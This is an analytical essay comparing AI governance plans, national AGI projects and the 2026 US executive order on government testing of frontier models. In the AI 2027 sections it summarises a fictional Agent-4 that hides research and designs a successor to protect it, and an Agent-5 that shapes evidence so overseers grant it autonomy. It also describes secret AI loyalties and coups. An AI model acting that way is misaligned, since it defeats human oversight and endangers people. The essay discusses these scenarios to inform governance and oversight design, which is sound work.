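Governments matter to this plan mainly because of security. Anyone who steals a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model, and Clymer expected the most capable states to try. Experts told him that a company could not prepare for such attacks without close help from government agencies, which have spent years breaking into companies and know methods that outsiders do not. The agencies would have to test Magma's defences while Magma was building them, so it could not wait until the last minute to involve them.

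He also wanted Magma to warn people of the danger and describe how well prepared the world is and what still needs doing. He thought it plausible that developers would build AI able to overpower humanity within four years, and he knew of no AI company that was saying this and clearly explaining the implications. He ranked such warnings among the most urgent preparations, alongside security and getting ready to use AI for safety research.

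He also suggested that Magma could win military contracts or build software that advises members of government, because careless AI would do particular harm in those settings. This would give Magma influence, but it would also make the state a customer of a company it may have to restrain. An official who relies on Magma's software for advice is in a weak position to judge whether Magma should stop.

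Clymer did not provide another check either. He compared the plan to a rough playbook, and did not intend it to be enforceable or to help a company justify its actions openly. As with Karnofsky's Magma, the plan depends entirely on the company's good intentions. This is riskier in Clymer's version, because a responsible company would for a time look much like one that simply wanted to win.

Self-destruction is the part of the plan most directly aimed at political will. A company that gives up a leading position shows that it believes its own warnings, which may make governments believe them too. Giving up the lead also eases the pressure on competitors and frees money for safety. Clymer thought the most important factor in the decision was perhaps whether Magma was among the leaders. A company that has fallen behind has less to lose by leaving the race than a leader does.

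A commenter on the plan guessed that if the leading company shut down, called on others to stop and asked for government help, there might be a 15% chance that the major actors would listen, but expected them to ignore a company that was not in the lead. If that is right, the companies that would lose least by shutting down would also achieve the least. Another commenter suggested that a company leaving the race should, instead of closing, spend all its remaining assets on safety research or lobbying, which would have some effect even if nobody paid attention to its departure.

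### What Bowman and Hobbhahn leave to the state

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what Anthropic or a similar developer would have to get right on the way to superhuman AI. Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, but he was giving his own view, not making commitments for the company. Most of the checklist is technical, which he attributed partly to his job. Government plays three fairly small roles in it.

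The first is as a judge. Bowman expected Anthropic to justify its riskier systems with safety cases, reports giving evidence that a system is safe under particular circumstances. The company's board would approve the most important decisions. Bowman trusted the board to decide reasonably, but saw that others might not. He thought the most obvious solution was for Anthropic to commit to accepting the decisions of outside organisations, possibly including government bodies, once these had enough technical skill.

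Bowman wanted these organisations to be so widely trusted that it would look highly suspicious for a leading developer to avoid all of them. Karnofsky's IAIA would have a similar informal legitimacy, but in Bowman's plan several organisations might share it, and some might belong to governments. Bowman called the need for them the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly address, because a company can't set up its own independent judge. Greenblatt, commenting on Bowman's checklist, doubted that the board was independent even then, and expected it to defer to experts who agreed with the company's leaders. If so, outside judges are even more important. Eighteen months later, Anthropic was still citing the lack of such organisations as a reason for limiting independent review.

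The state's second role is to prepare society. Bowman thought companies should help governments strengthen outside defences, such as the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. He also wrote that Anthropic lacked the expertise, authority and legitimacy to deal alone with society-wide effects such as changes in the labour market.

The third part comes at the end, once AI is broadly superhuman. Bowman expected governments to be so heavily involved by then that the company would have few major decisions left. If it still had major decisions to make, he thought its main objective should be to pass them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well. He allowed that some of these institutions might not exist yet.

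Greenblatt objected that a government that took charge at that point might build vastly superhuman AI as quickly as possible. He wanted a plan to delay that step, perhaps for at least five years after AI matched top human experts. He also pointed out that officials would probably seek help from the people already writing plans, so a plan that ends when the government takes charge leaves out guidance the government may need.

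Governments have a small role in the short-timeline plan that Marius Hobbhahn published in January 2025. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and most of his plan is technical and security work for AI developers. His reaction to *AI 2040* in July 2026 suggests that he did think governments mattered. Mowshowitz reports that Hobbhahn first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, but then decided that this was because the problem is so hard, and called Plan A a good plan.

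### Taking political will as given

Greenblatt takes a level of political will as given and asks what to do at that level, but raising it could be the most useful thing a plan does. He estimates that takeover risk is 68 percentage points lower under his Plan A than under his Plan E, so moving one percentage point of probability from E to A would lower the overall risk by about 0.68 points, more than the half point in the earlier illustration. This calculation assumes that the plans cause the whole difference in risk and that somebody can move the world all the way from E to A. A campaign that moved it by one step would reduce the risk less but would be easier.

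Greenblatt treats political will as something that can change, and he recommends trying to raise it under Plan E, where hardly anything else is possible. In his comments on Bowman's checklist, he also described two ways of making coordination more likely. One is to make governments more willing to make the sacrifices it requires, for example by demonstrating the AI capabilities that would most worry national security officials. The other is to reduce those sacrifices. Better satellite tracking of data centres and better verification would make cheating harder to hide, and companies could use large amounts of AI labour to develop them.

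The second method is promising because it does not require anyone to care more about AI risk. If a government rejected a slowdown because it could not tell whether its rival was cheating, research on verification might lead it to accept the same slowdown, even where years of campaigning had not.

But easier coordination does not settle what the parties would agree to. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs. The United States and China could both reasonably fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects military-linked sites and who gets the benefits afterwards. This is a good reason to have plans for low political will. It also means campaigners could convince both governments of the danger and still not get an agreement.

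Mowshowitz answers the claim that America or China would never accept such a deal with "Not with that attitude", and tells anyone who believes it to start work on an alternative. He adds that the US government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. That is fair evidence that governments can change course quickly, but weaker evidence that they would move towards a long slowdown with a rival.

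It is uncertain whether a published plan can bring about such a change. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought much of the scenario was too strange to persuade people who work in everyday politics. Another guessed that politicians' staff would read it and that its authors would be more likely to be asked for advice as a result. The second commenter's example, though far short of a treaty, was Kokotajlo's interview with Senator Bernie Sanders, which they thought would have been less likely without *AI 2027*.

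A better argument for campaigning is that it can be useful without fully succeeding. Greenblatt called the AI Futures Project's Plan A unlikely but worth pushing for, since partial or poorer versions would still help and might lead to better ones. Mowshowitz counts him among the people behind the project, so this is an insider's view. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that the plan would work as written, but thought that attempting it might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to shut AI development down. In both cases, political will grows while the plan is under way, so not all of it is needed at the start.

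### Preparing for too little political will

Planning for low political will might also help to keep it low. If a company shows officials a plan for coping with a few months of lead time, they may conclude that a few months is enough. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* concedes a similar risk with low-tax alignment methods ("taxes" are the extra burdens of making AI safe). People might use good plans as an excuse to call for developing AI at full speed, which would be disastrous if the plans then failed. The article argues that researchers should still be honest about what they have found, and that the potential benefit is worth the risk. Low-tax methods also reduce the need for cooperation, because a careless company is more likely to adopt them.

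A more serious worry is that what companies and governments do while they prepare could make later cooperation harder. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, unilateral advantage and a global moratorium on frontier AI. Moving from cooperation to either of the others is relatively easy, but moving from unilateral advantage to cooperation is far harder, because acting alone and intensifying the race damage the trust that cooperation needs.

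Greenblatt's Plan B carries some of this risk. If the United States gains its one to three years by holding China back, China has less reason to believe a later American offer to slow down together. The sabotage in the AI Futures Project's Plan B would make such an offer even harder to believe. Clymer's Magma might have a similar problem at home. It would be warning officials that AI could overpower humanity while building more capable AI at nearly full speed, and they might reasonably judge it by its actions.

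Most of the safety research in Greenblatt's Plans C and D does not have this drawback, because governments running a slowdown would also need secure data centres, reliable tests and ways to get safety research out of AI. Preparing only for a slowdown is also riskier than preparing for Plan D. Researchers who prepare for Plan D will have years to do whatever they neglected if governments unexpectedly agree to a ten-year slowdown. If they prepare only for the slowdown and it never comes, a company may reach the handoff with a few months, or no time, to develop safeguards.

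## A national project and the committee that controls it

A government may want to control AI without wanting to slow it down. Fear of a rival state or an overly powerful company could lead officials to take charge, even if almost none of them would accept a ten-year slowdown. Greenblatt's Plan B needs a government that uses its lead to work on safety, but one that takes control because of a rivalry may prefer to use that lead to win.

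A national project is frontier AI development that one government directs, whether or not it owns the companies. There are roughly three degrees of direction:

- **Contracts and security rules.** The companies stay separate and private. The government buys from them, vets their staff and sets rules for guarding their models.
- **Forced consolidation.** The government moves computing power, and often staff, into one project, so that companies outside it can no longer train leading models. Investors may still own the shares.
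- **Public ownership.** The state owns the project and employs its researchers.

People often use "nationalisation" for all three, but consolidation probably brings the largest change. As long as several companies exist, a researcher who thinks one of them is reckless can move to another, and officials can compare what the companies tell them. Consolidation removes both options, regardless of who owns the shares.

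### Consolidation without nationalisation

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how the US government might be able to force consolidation under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work.

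The Act lets the executive make a company accept contracts that national defence requires, and control how the materials, services and facilities essential to that work are distributed. The government could therefore order a leading AI company to work on its project and allocate the necessary chips and data centres to that project. Other companies would keep their offices, staff and shareholders but lack the computing power to train a leading model. This would effectively ban frontier training outside the project without the government having to buy any company.

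Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but says it is disputed whether the government could do it in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. A company that lost its data centres would presumably sue. Even if the suit failed, the delay could matter a great deal to a government that thinks it is a few months ahead of a rival.

She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, and asks only how to make a centralised project safer if it happens. The idea already had official support when she wrote. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to race for AGI.

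### Aschenbrenner's argument for "the Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, and later founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. One of them, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

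Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the large cloud computing firms, perhaps like the Department of Defense's relationship with Boeing. He allows for literal nationalisation but does not expect it. In his scenario, the companies merge more or less voluntarily, which in the terms used above is consolidation with only a little visible force. Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

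His main claim, which he calls descriptive, is that the Project will happen whether or not it is good. His evidence is mostly historical. In February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. The government was similarly slow at first to pursue the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter of 1939 it gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, but by December 1941 it had launched a full-scale programme.

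These examples show that a government can act suddenly after ignoring a problem, but they are weaker evidence about what it will do. The Manhattan Project was a single state programme, but for Covid vaccines the US government signed contracts with several competing companies and left them separate. A frightened government might take the same approach to AI companies as it did to vaccine makers.

Aschenbrenner also argues that the Project is the only sane option. His argument has four main premises:

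1. Superintelligence will arrive within years and will decide who has military power.
2. Rival states will steal it if they can.
3. Only a state can protect it from them.
4. Only a state has a suitable chain of command for it.

The argument depends on its premise about timing more than it may seem to. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expects superintelligence soon afterwards. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, found the essays useful but noted how much they rely on speculation and projection. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the claim of imminence rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. AI has advanced quickly since 2024, so doubts about the dates are now less persuasive. But the premise also includes the claim that a lead of a few months could decide a war.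 Fast progress in software is not enough to show that, because a military advantage also depends on factories, trained forces and whether commanders trust the new systems.

Much of the case for the Project depends on fast progress. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation may be appropriate if progress is slower. He rejects it for a fast transition because he expects a year in which the situation changes every week and leaders have to make hard choices based on ambiguous data. He compares this to fighting a war.

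The premise about theft is probably the strongest. Aschenbrenner thinks that China could steal both the algorithms and the finished models of American companies, and that other states would follow. A careful company's precautions would then matter little, since the thief could run the same model without them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by RAND, an American think tank, which found that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models.

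Intelligence agencies could, however, vet a company's staff, test its defences and guard its data centres under a contract, without a merger. Clymer's plan for Magma relies on such help. Aschenbrenner would answer that the necessary measures, such as constantly monitoring researchers and limiting their freedom to leave, go so far that the company becomes part of the state in practice. But several companies could each follow such rules without merging. Although putting all the best models and researchers in one project would make them easier to guard, a single successful spy could then steal everything.

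His argument about the chain of command starts from the idea that superintelligence would be a weapon. Nobody would let a chief executive control nuclear weapons, and a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained democratic governments. He writes that AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested.

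This is a good argument against leaving the decision to a company, but it assumes that the existing restraints on a government would still work once it had superintelligence. Many of those restraints depend on people's ability to refuse. A president who wants to seize power needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and enough of them may refuse. An appendix to *AI 2027* points out that what human soldiers are willing to fight for matters less once an army of AI-controlled drones and robots is stronger than the human one. An AI trained mainly to obey might not refuse any order. Superintelligence could therefore weaken the institutions that the Project would rely on to control it.

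### Sabotage and the case against a single project

Aschenbrenner wants the Project partly because it would give America a clear lead over authoritarian states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would try to prevent such a lead. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In Hastings-Woodhouse's summary of their view, a state that fears a rival's AI project can begin with spying and cyberattacks, and is likely to escalate if these fail. She wants an American project to prepare for nuclear-armed rivals to threaten military action, even nuclear strikes, if they believe the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage.

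Sabotage is a particular problem for a national project, although a private company with the same technology would also be frightening. A government project makes the state's intentions clearer, especially if its supporters describe it as a race to be won. An attack on it is also an attack on the state, so both sides would find it harder to treat the incident as a crime against a business.

Aschenbrenner expects sabotage and wants the government to defend the data centres against it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the defence would work, and nobody has good evidence either way. In the story by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, American cyberattacks in early 2027 do little serious damage to China's main AI site because China has already cut it off from outside networks. But a year later, in the slowdown ending, better AI lets the United States slow the Chinese project by 40%.

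There is also a case for keeping several projects even if no foreign state interferes. If the leaders of a single project choose a bad safety method, nobody else will be trying a different one at the same level of capability. Rival companies also have a commercial reason to expose each other's mistakes, which a merger would remove. The merged project would concentrate more power than any company has now.

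The best argument for a single project is safety, and Aschenbrenner and Hastings-Woodhouse both make it. A single project would reduce inaction risk at home, because it can set one threshold for pausing and no domestic rival can undercut it. But regulators could achieve much of this benefit by applying the same thresholds to several separate companies. The choice depends largely on whether regulators could act quickly enough, and on whether one fears a careless company more than bad leadership at the only project. Neither arrangement removes the pressure from China, and a single project might increase it by pooling America's resources.

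### How officials enter the company in AI 2027

The most detailed account of how a national project might develop is the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which the leading American company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. China consolidates first. Its leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and over the next year the country's best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The American government gains control of OpenBrain more gradually, mostly through an ordinary defence contract.

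| Date in the story | What the US government does |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Department of Defense hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research |
| January 2027 | A few dozen officials learn what OpenBrain's newest model can do, which the public doesn't know |
| February 2027 | The president rejects nationalisation and adds security requirements. China steals the model anyway, and military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team |
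| May 2027 | The contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models |
| August 2027 | The White House wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and draws up a plan to give it other companies' data centres |
| October 2027 | The White House expands the contract to create the Oversight Committee |

OpenBrain has reason to cooperate because its leaders think only the executive branch can stop them. In their notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. The White House can also cut red tape for OpenBrain and might slow its competitors. When those competitors ask for regulation in July 2027, OpenBrain already has enough support from the president to prevent it.

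Most of the officials who know about the newest models are not there to judge the models' safety. Kokotajlo and Lifland put 50 officials in the inner circle: 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute. The company has 200 people in the circle, 10 of whom work on alignment.

Greater security also has a drawback that Aschenbrenner's argument leaves out. When OpenBrain's staff need clearances, the company sidelines or fires AI safety sympathisers for fear that they will become whistleblowers. One Chinese source survives the checks and keeps passing on secrets until the wiretaps in August. The White House sets up the committee only after a whistleblower leaks the memo about OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, so more thorough vetting might have prevented the committee from being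 created.

### What the committee votes on

When the White House sets up this joint committee of executives and officials, it considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up after intense protests from the company's staff. The chief executive therefore helps to oversee OpenBrain's own project, which is the one that most needs oversight.

Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. They argue that years of progress are now happening in weeks, and that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes, as a compromise, adding safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

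The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so only two of its ten members have to change sides to change the outcome. The summary of AI 2027 notes that the company and defence officials who make this decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop, keeps it from appearing, and produces plenty of reassuring evidence. The committee happily gives it more autonomy. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop while it is winning, and he agrees. The two countries' AI systems later join forces against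 humans, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory through which its copies communicate, so they have to write to each other in English that people and weaker AI systems can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times the expertise it had before. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its research, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has been hiding what it learned about the inner workings of AI, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

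OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so the company loses its lead over DeepCent. In this ending, the committee's vote gives people time to investigate, and outside researchers find the proof using methods that don't depend on Agent-4 telling the truth. If the committee had voted to slow down and then just asked Agent-4 for an explanation, it might have learned nothing.

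### How the projects merge

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain becomes a full national project. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain, and sells most of their computing power to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Another 20% remains elsewhere in the United States because it is too scattered to move, supports critical services or is hard to secure.

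Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the merger would be a huge political and legal nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted. In the story, the companies accept token payments for their computing power and don't sue. In return, their leaders and many of their staff join the merged project. The law gives the president a way to do this, but he can act quickly only because the companies' leaders have agreed.

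The companies' agreement gives the president their computing power, but it also removes OpenBrain's best-informed critics. In July, these companies were asking for regulation to slow OpenBrain, and in November their chief executives have seats inside it.

The enlarged committee includes five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, one of whom is the president. The full committee must approve every change to the "Spec", the document that sets out the goals and rules OpenBrain wants its AI to follow. The committee's formal orders to the AI take priority over those of any individual leader. Every member can also read the logs of all interactions with the most powerful models, which makes it harder for any member to use an AI to plot against the others.

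### To whom the superintelligence is aligned

By April 2028 the project has built a superintelligence called Safer-4. Its alignment training has apparently worked, which leaves the question of whose intentions it should follow. The scenario's summary describes it as aligned to senior OpenBrain and government officials, which gives them power over humanity's future. It is not aligned to the American public or Congress.

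The committee discusses this question but mostly tries to avoid answering it. Its members ask whether the Spec should balance the interests of all humans or only of Americans, or perhaps weigh the views of each committee member equally. They also ask whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself.

The 2028 election shows how much depends on the committee members' restraint. Safer-3, an earlier model, could already be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee decides to give both main parties equal access to it. Some members do this out of idealism, but the committee is also worried about whistleblowers and expects Congress, the courts and the public to object to anything else. Congress, the courts and the public therefore still have some influence over the committee, although none of them can give the AI orders.

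The public knows little about who is in charge. When the government releases a smaller version of Safer-4, it secretly instructs the model to improve people's feelings about AI. During the campaign, the vice president describes the committee as a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to control the AI. The vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow, and he wins the election easily.

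Most people's lives then improve enormously as many diseases are cured and poverty ends, but a tiny group still controls the AI. Around 2030, the AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a world government that carries the United Nations name but is obviously under American control. The ending is happy mainly because the committee chooses to use its power fairly well, and worse members in the same structure could have done almost anything they wanted.

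### The committee, a board and an outside monitor

The committee is unusual when judged by the four questions asked of Magma and the International AI Agency (IAIA). It can see more than any outside body could, because its members run the project, but it depends on the AI to explain research that people can no longer follow. It can decide whether to use a model and what goals the next one should have. Because the president is a member, it can compel the project's staff and, through the government, rival companies. Very few people can check it. Members can watch one another, and staff can protest or leak, but no outside body in the story can reliably overrule the committee.

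Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress instead create a board of civilian technical experts for a centralised project. The board would have the legal power to approve or reject the training of larger models and particular uses of them inside the project. She bases it partly on the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It can only make recommendations, but she wants the new board's decisions to be binding.

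| | Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* | Board proposed by Hastings-Woodhouse | Karnofsky's IAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Executives and officials who run the project | Civilian technical experts | Independent experts |
| What it can see | One project, from the inside | One project, with the same access as staff working on site | Ideally every major project, from the outside |
| Main power | Commands the project and its AI | Can forbid training or use of a model | Advises or, with a treaty, may order states to act |
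| Who can check it | Mostly its own members | The president and Senate through appointments, and Congress by law | Unclear |

The project's technical staff would also have to present a safety case before the project could start training a large model, use it internally or give it more access, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. If a supermajority meant two-thirds, a ten-member body would need seven votes to go ahead. The 6–4 vote to continue that starts the race ending in *AI 2027* would then have fallen short, and Agent-4 would have been stopped. *AI 2027* treats continuing and slowing down as equal options, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse requires the people who want to continue to prove their case.

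Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run, so her board wouldn't have to notice every danger itself. Staff would do this through one designated person, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. They would justify the halt within about an hour. More senior people would have to approve a longer one, and the board would make the final decision. She compares this to the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. Staff could abuse the power to sabotage the project, but she accepts that risk because dangerous behaviour might leave very little time to react.

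Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and give it no say in how the government uses AI strategically, partly so that the board does not become too powerful. She admits that safety and strategy overlap, since fear of falling behind can change how much risk people accept. For the same reason, she wants the officials who assess China's progress to work separately from those who build the AI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project later thought that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less careful.

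A supermajority rule is only useful if the government respects it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. A government that created the project to beat China might change the law or replace the board instead. Her proposal therefore needs considerable political will, even though rivalry could produce the situation it starts from.

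An outside monitor such as the IAIA would see less of any one project than the committee does, but it could compare several, and its members would lose nothing if one project slowed down. Its main difficulty would be access. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company. The institute therefore learns nothing about OpenBrain's most dangerous models while the company uses them only internally. OpenBrain can't shut out the officials on the committee in this way, which is an advantage of having the state inside the company.

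### Stopping a small group from seizing power

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they hope their scenario does not happen. Among other lessons, they conclude that an individual or small group with total control over superintelligence could seize total power and then rule without regard for the law, the public or even their former allies. They also conclude that secrecy will leave little oversight of the most important decisions.

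Their appendix on power grabs describes how this could happen. A few people at the company might give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve everyone but works for them and builds its successors to do the same. Or someone could openly use an official position. A president might claim command of military AI as commander-in-chief, or the Spec might put a chief executive at the top of the AI's chain of command. That chief executive could then order the AI to make the next model secretly loyal to them. The appendix suggests that this might not even be illegal. In a later scenario on its blog, the AI Futures Project described a chief executive who does take over.

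*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, recommended that developers make AI refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and check models for secret loyalties. It also recommended giving several independent groups access to the most powerful AI, so that a few leaders could not keep its abilities to themselves.

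The committee in *AI 2027* adopts a limited version of this. Its shared logs make it hard for one member to use the AI against the others, and secret loyalties are harder to hide because the newer models reason in readable English. These rules protect the members from each other, but if most of them agreed to keep power permanently, the logs would do little to stop them, because they would reveal the plan only to the committee. Equal access for the opposition candidate in 2028 gives some protection to people outside the committee, but the committee could withdraw it.

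An AI that refuses to help with a coup would be a stronger safeguard, because it would restore the kind of check that a general provides by disobeying an illegal order. But it would also have to refuse the committee, which controls the Spec. Someone outside the committee would therefore need to know what the Spec contains and be able to test whether the AI follows it. Publishing the Spec would help, and so would giving Congress and the courts their own experts with access to the models.

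Hastings-Woodhouse, who otherwise leaves the concentration of power outside her study, wants the project to plan for an internal coup. She suggests that stopping one might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Either could work early on, while people can still turn off the data centres and the armed forces don't depend on the project's AI. Both would be much less useful once the military had adopted that AI, so the government would have to put them in place before it knew whether it needed them.

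## National security agencies as evaluators and gatekeepers

A government can also leave AI development to separate private companies and try to control it by having its security or intelligence agencies examine what those companies build. These agencies may test frontier models (the most capable of their time), set conditions for their release, or direct the response to a dangerous one. An agency that only tests models is an evaluator. It becomes a gatekeeper if companies have to wait for its approval, either because the law requires it or because they are afraid to go ahead without it.

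A civilian standards body may run similar tests, but it publishes its methods so that outsiders can repeat and criticise them. An agency that buys or builds AI tests it mainly to find out whether it is useful. One agency can have several of these roles. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, both tests frontier models and uses them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is a civilian body within the Commerce Department. But when it agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, the tests were to take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

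### How Mythos changed American policy

The second Trump administration began by dismissing worries about AI safety. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that told AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

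In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only a limited group of organisations use it. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials also began discussing government review of new models before release, an idea they had mocked a year earlier.

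Trump was due to sign an order in late May but called off the ceremony, saying he worried that it would weaken America in its competition with China. Officials had considered making government approval compulsory, and an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March, objected to the order. He dropped his objection after officials cut the review period to 30 days, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Trump signed the order on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

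### What the order asks of each agency

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work among several bodies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks.

| Body | Main tasks under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA and CISA together | Build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and a voluntary framework for early access |
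| Director of the NSA | Decide, after consulting other officials, when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" |
| Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | Set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes |
| CISA | Strengthen civilian federal systems and help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools |
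| Commerce, through its standards institute | Give advice on the tests and the framework |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

A participating company can ask whether a model under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not from public release as several news reports said.

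Under the order, none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The tests are classified, so a company may learn its result without the public learning how the agencies reached it.

The tests are also much narrower than those of Karnofsky's International AI Agency (IAIA), because they measure only cyber abilities. A model that could help terrorists make a virus, or that hid its goals from its makers, would not count as a covered model unless it was also good at hacking. And a company can use a dangerous model internally for as long as it likes before telling anyone. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, pointed out that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain similarly keeps Britain's AI Security Institute away from its internal models.

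Lawyers doubted that the framework would remain voluntary in practice. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggested that it might be nearly mandatory, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny. The order leaves open what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the developer still disagree about a flaw. The Brennan Center concluded that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, but would have to consider how the government might retaliate.

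### From June to December

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework and met the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House would discuss it with companies that week, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the NSA had a key role in the testing programme. In late August, DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the agency's deputy director, who did not say which companies were taking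 part, wanted access to "all" models.

Meanwhile CAISI was losing its public role. The Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, the web page about its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, although The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautioned that this did not mean the programme had ended. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. In an August letter, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to explain this and the reported removal of two CAISI leaders, and complained that the centre had no permanent director.

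The security agencies were still working with the companies in December. On the 2nd, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weakened some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed these discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected systems (summarised in The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026).

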